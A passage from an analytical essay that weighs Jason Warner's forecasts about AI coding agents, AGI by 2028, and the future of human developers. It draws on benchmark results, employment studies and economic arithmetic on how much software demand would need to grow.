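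The AI tools of late 2026 probably no longer slow experienced developers down. But the pilot and the Anthropic estimate are both about people working with AI, so they are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

Warner's "couple of years" ended around August 2026. By then his forecast had come true for well-defined programming jobs with checkable answers, but not for software that companies could leave to choose, complete and release its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours that spring, and a system that could do a day's work half the time would fit any sensible description of a junior developer. That success rate is useful when someone checks the result, but it is far too low for unsupervised work on a bank's payment system.

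### Harnesses became simpler

In August 2024 Warner also told AI Native Dev that developers were working around the weaknesses of models "by putting agents around them", and predicted that these agents would "fall away" as the models improved. By "agents" he meant what programmers now call harnesses.

Kant's account from July 2026 supports part of this. He told Latent Space that Poolside's harness had only about six tools, for jobs such as running commands, writing files and fetching web pages. He disliked giving a model many tools and preferred to give it a container (a closed-off working environment) where it could write short programs to do whatever it needed. He predicted that within 12 months nobody would be filling a model's instructions with 20 or 30 tools.

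But Kant also said that "models today cannot be trained without harnesses". To learn from running code, a model needs some way to run it. He thought a specialised harness could still make a model more efficient, as a good manual helps a capable worker.

Harnesses also control what an agent may do. Poolside's defence customers needed tight limits on access, and those limits are still necessary with a more capable model, which can do more damage with the wrong permissions. The parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses have shrunk, but the parts that connect it to other systems and limit its access remain. Warner may have changed his mind by May 2025, when his definition of AGI included "the LLM itself plus some systems".

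### Freelance projects and the 2028 date

Warner's definition of AGI covers information work in general, so programming tests alone can't show whether a system meets it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a closer test. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with the freelancers' work, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which they find its version at least as good.

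The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, more than 16 times the original best. It also reported scores of about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the result depended heavily on which model a client used.

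According to Anthropic's figure, Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. A client would need to check every project to find the failures, and for some kinds of work that takes nearly as much skill as doing the job. Projects in the index also come with a finished brief, while much of an employee's information work is finding out what the brief should be.

The deadline for Warner's AGI forecast is May 2028, and the forecast looks more plausible now than when he made it. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to about 860 by then, or roughly five months of full-time work. That extrapolation applies to tasks with checkable answers. His forecast also covers the rest of information work, which is harder, and METR had not found any of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

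## What work would remain for human developers

If Warner's date is right, AI will be able to do a person's information work by May 2028. But he told Dare to Disrupt in August 2024 that he didn't think developers would "ever go away", though their job would look "drastically different".

### Two kinds of developer

Warner told AI Native Dev that there are two types of developer, though he admitted this was too simple. One type wants a working application and sees everything else, including source code, as a means to that end. The other loves to "chase the stack", working down through the layers of a system to find out why it behaves that way.

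Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. The first type of developer reports this to the AI and accepts a fix once the complaints stop, while the second wants to know the cause. Perhaps the bank took the payment but confirmed it late, so the shop's program recorded the payment as failed and charged the customer again. Warner thought AI would suit both types. The first might never see source code again, and the second could investigate faults faster and more deeply than before.

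His interviewer, Guy Podjarny, compared the two types to product managers, who decide what to build, and architects, who know how the parts of a system fit together. Warner broadly agreed. The future job he describes is a lot like his own work as a chief technology officer. He called himself a "very average developer" who had trouble seeing lines of code but could see whole systems, and said this made him a better chief technology officer than programmer.

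Warner bases his argument that the second type will still matter on Heroku, where the simple path worked about 80% of the time. He expects AI-made software to follow the same pattern. Most requests will produce a working program, but sometimes people will have to deal with the system underneath, and a few cases will need very specialised work.

This is a good argument for having an expert available, because people who don't understand a system often can't tell when a problem falls outside the easy 80%. The shop's owner may think the double charges are fixed when they have only become rarer. It is a weaker argument for the expert being human, because Heroku's easy path was a fixed product, while the range of jobs AI can handle keeps growing. AI can also investigate some of the hard cases. In 2024, Warner was impressed when Poolside's model traced a long, confusing error message to the faulty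 code.

### Which skills gain value

Warner told Dare to Disrupt that future developers would need "base knowledge, judgment, taste and discernment". He didn't define these separately, but said developers need them to decide whether the AI's work is good enough for the purpose, and to keep improving it if it isn't. He also told AI Native Dev that developers would mostly need to understand what to ask. He thought they would always need the fundamentals of software, just as hardware engineers need to know the basics of parts they don't work on.

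Judging by Warner's examples, memorised detail loses value. He joked about ffmpeg, a video-processing program with so many options that he was always impressed when a model gave him a command that worked. He also said that he no longer had to deal with configuration files the way he had five years earlier. The same should apply to programming interfaces, the exact names and settings through which one program calls another. A developer who knew hundreds of them by heart used to save a lot of time, but a model can now supply them.

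Warner expects two groups to lose out. He said developers who refuse to use AI are "already on the long tail to obsolescence", apart from a few who work with unusual languages or microprocessors. The other group is people who don't program but spend their days clicking through business applications that someone else built. He said this work "goes away", a much harsher prediction than any he made about developers. Many office workers do at least some of this work, so his optimism about jobs doesn't extend far beyond his own profession.

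### Beginners

Warner has said very different things about how AI affects beginners. In early 2024, he warned on SuperDataScience that AI tools could be "disastrous" for them. By May 2025, Pringle reported, he was calling AI the "perfect learning environment" for people early in their careers, because it was like having an "infinitely patient senior person" next to them. A newcomer could ask what a body of code was for, where to start reading, or why its developers had built it that way.

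Both statements can be true. A beginner may release faulty code because she can't see what is wrong with it, and still learn a lot by asking questions. The tools also improved a good deal between the two interviews.

The evidence on whether beginners benefit is mixed. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, covers several experiments. In one, programmers using GitHub Copilot finished tasks 56% faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. In a call centre, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less-skilled staff. But when researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the weaker entrepreneurs earned less than similar ones without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. The *Science* study of GitHub found that experienced developers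 got almost all the gains.

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A beginner can tell whether she has finished a short, well-defined job, but running a business or maintaining a large program takes judgment she doesn't have yet. An AI that answers patiently may help her develop that judgment if she asks questions instead of just accepting the code. *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr.ca, 2026), a conference talk on the next generation of engineers, similarly argues that AI can "raise the floor" for developers.

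### Why judgment would stay human

Warner's AGI forecast makes his list of human skills hard to defend. Deciding whether a program is good enough is information work, so an AI that could do a person's information work could presumably decide that too. He says his definition "doesn't mean replace", but this doesn't explain why a company would pay a person to do what its software can do.

Warner told Dare to Disrupt in passing that software development is "almost fully deterministic", with "almost" there because human taste is involved. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, but there is no such test for whether people will like it. Training methods that rely on running code should therefore improve a model's coding faster than its taste. METR's finding that AI did badly at designing new evaluations fits this. Still, slower progress on taste might only delay the automation of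 work that depends on it by a few years.

A better argument is that people will keep some of the work for reasons other than ability. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has taken over much of the building. But a team still has to answer to customers, courts and regulators for what it delivers, and society can choose to keep it that way through law and custom even if AI becomes very reliable. The essay also argues that once every competitor can hand a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives a company any advantage, so people move on to harder decisions.

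The essay cites research on 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This suggests that writing code wasn't the main limit on releases, although some of the extra code may have been longer than necessary. In another dataset, only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in what users saved. The developers in that dataset had chosen to share their records, so they may not be typical.

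Accountability is the strongest reply to Warner because it doesn't depend on AI staying bad at anything. It supports the view that some human developers will still be needed, but it is a much weaker argument that as many will be, because one person could be accountable for the work of a hundred agents. The essay compares the future engineer to a crane operator, and a building site needs far fewer crane operators than it would need labourers to carry the same loads by hand.

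### Growth or cuts

At the Fortune conference, Warner said that companies could use AI either to magnify their workforce or to cut it, and that he preferred the first because it could lead to more growth. Kant expects developers to become more like technical leads, who set a team's direction and review its work. But a human team usually has several programmers for each lead. If every developer leads a team of agents, demand for software will have to grow several times over, or companies will need fewer developers.

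If Q is the number of programs people make in a year and h is the human hours each one takes, the total work is Q × h. When AI cuts h by a fraction r, the total stays the same only if Q grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

| Fall in human hours per program | Growth in software needed to keep total hours the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

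Kant and Warner expected the "surface area of software" to grow a thousandfold, which is far more than enough by these numbers. If hours per program fell by 80% and the number of programs grew a thousandfold, the world would need 200 times as much of developers' time. Based on Darling's figure of about 24 million developers, that would take 4.8 billion people, more than half of humanity. Growth on that scale could happen only if nearly all the new programs took almost no developer time.

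Warner expects most of the growth to be in simple software that anyone can make, which weakens the case that growth will protect developers' jobs. Suppose amateurs make nearly all of the new programs, while the number made by developers doubles and each takes 80% fewer hours. Developers' total hours would fall by 60% even though far more software was being made. AI as Normal Technology implies that amateurs probably won't take over, because people made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and the hard part of programming turned out to be judgment rather than syntax.

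So far, demand for software has grown quickly enough that companies have needed more developers, even though each one produces more. The economist James Bessen calculates in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026) that US software output per developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. The country had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

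An 80% cut in hours would be much harder for demand to offset. Output would have to grow fivefold to keep total hours the same, which would take about 18 years at 9.3% a year. If AI made the cut in five years, output would have to grow by 38% a year. Cheaper software would probably speed up demand, but prices may not fall as far as human hours do, because companies also have to pay for the AI. Bessen also warns that demand can run out. Cheaper cloth created textile jobs for more than a century, until people had enough clothes. He doesn't expect this to happen to software soon, and AI as Normal Technology takes the same view, but neither source establishes where the limit is.

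Some companies have already chosen to cut jobs and cited AI, though their announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology, Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. The essay also cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI but only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. SIEPR describes a study in which companies that adopted business AI tools increased employment by 10% over the next two years. But growing companies may also be the most willing to spend money on AI, so the study doesn't prove that Warner's preferred choice benefits companies.

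### Who gets hired

The main opposing view is that AI will take entry-level jobs first. SIEPR reports that Dario Amodei has predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%, though his original warning, in May 2025, was specifically about entry-level jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge, which is mostly what new graduates have. Companies have also traditionally hired new graduates for routine tasks that are easy to check. Warner expected AI to master software early because computers can check code, and that reasoning applies especially well to these tasks.

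Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American companies. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

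The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. Warner presents a choice between growth and cuts, but a company can also keep its current developers and not hire new ones.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs also tend to need a degree, and accounting for education cut the difference between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. That might mean that something else was hurting graduates, or that AI hurts them because degrees largely teach codified knowledge. The gap also looks much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The researchers trace this discrepancy mainly to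 education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for software (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*).

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, and it hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer jobs. For software developers alone, the first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up or grew. But American interest rates had started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. SIEPR points out that AI models were still very limited in 2022, and that once the researchers control for other causes, the entry-level decline becomes notable only in 2024. AI is a more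 believable cause of the later part of the decline than of its beginning.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a national household survey to track workers of all ages in occupations where programming is an important skill. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT was released. To allow for slumps in particular industries, they calculated what would have happened if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Even with this adjustment, annual growth has been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT's release. The method can't distinguish the effect of AI from that of other changes that affected coders in particular. One possibility is a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of software development.

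This slowdown is compatible with Bessen's record number of developers. Software developers made up only about 37% of Crane and Soto's group in 2022, and the group also includes database administrators and the shrinking occupation of "computer programmer". Employment in the whole group was still growing. More recently, according to SIEPR, online job ads for developers have been growing faster than those for other occupations.

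Evidence from other countries is mixed too. SIEPR cites research that found a similar effect on the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in Britain, beginning in 2022. That early start raises the same doubt about the cause as in America. A large Danish study, which linked data on workers' use of AI to their employers, found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Because the study was built around workers who use AI, it may reveal little about beginners whom companies never hired.

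The studies fit Warner's claim that developers won't disappear, at least up to mid-2026, but they are much less encouraging about his idea of AI as a patient senior colleague for beginners. A beginner usually needs a job before she can learn from a person or an AI at work. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, there will eventually be too few developers with the judgment that Warner's future depends on, because today's senior developers mostly acquired theirs by doing junior work. AI might teach that judgment some other way, but the employment data can't show whether it does.
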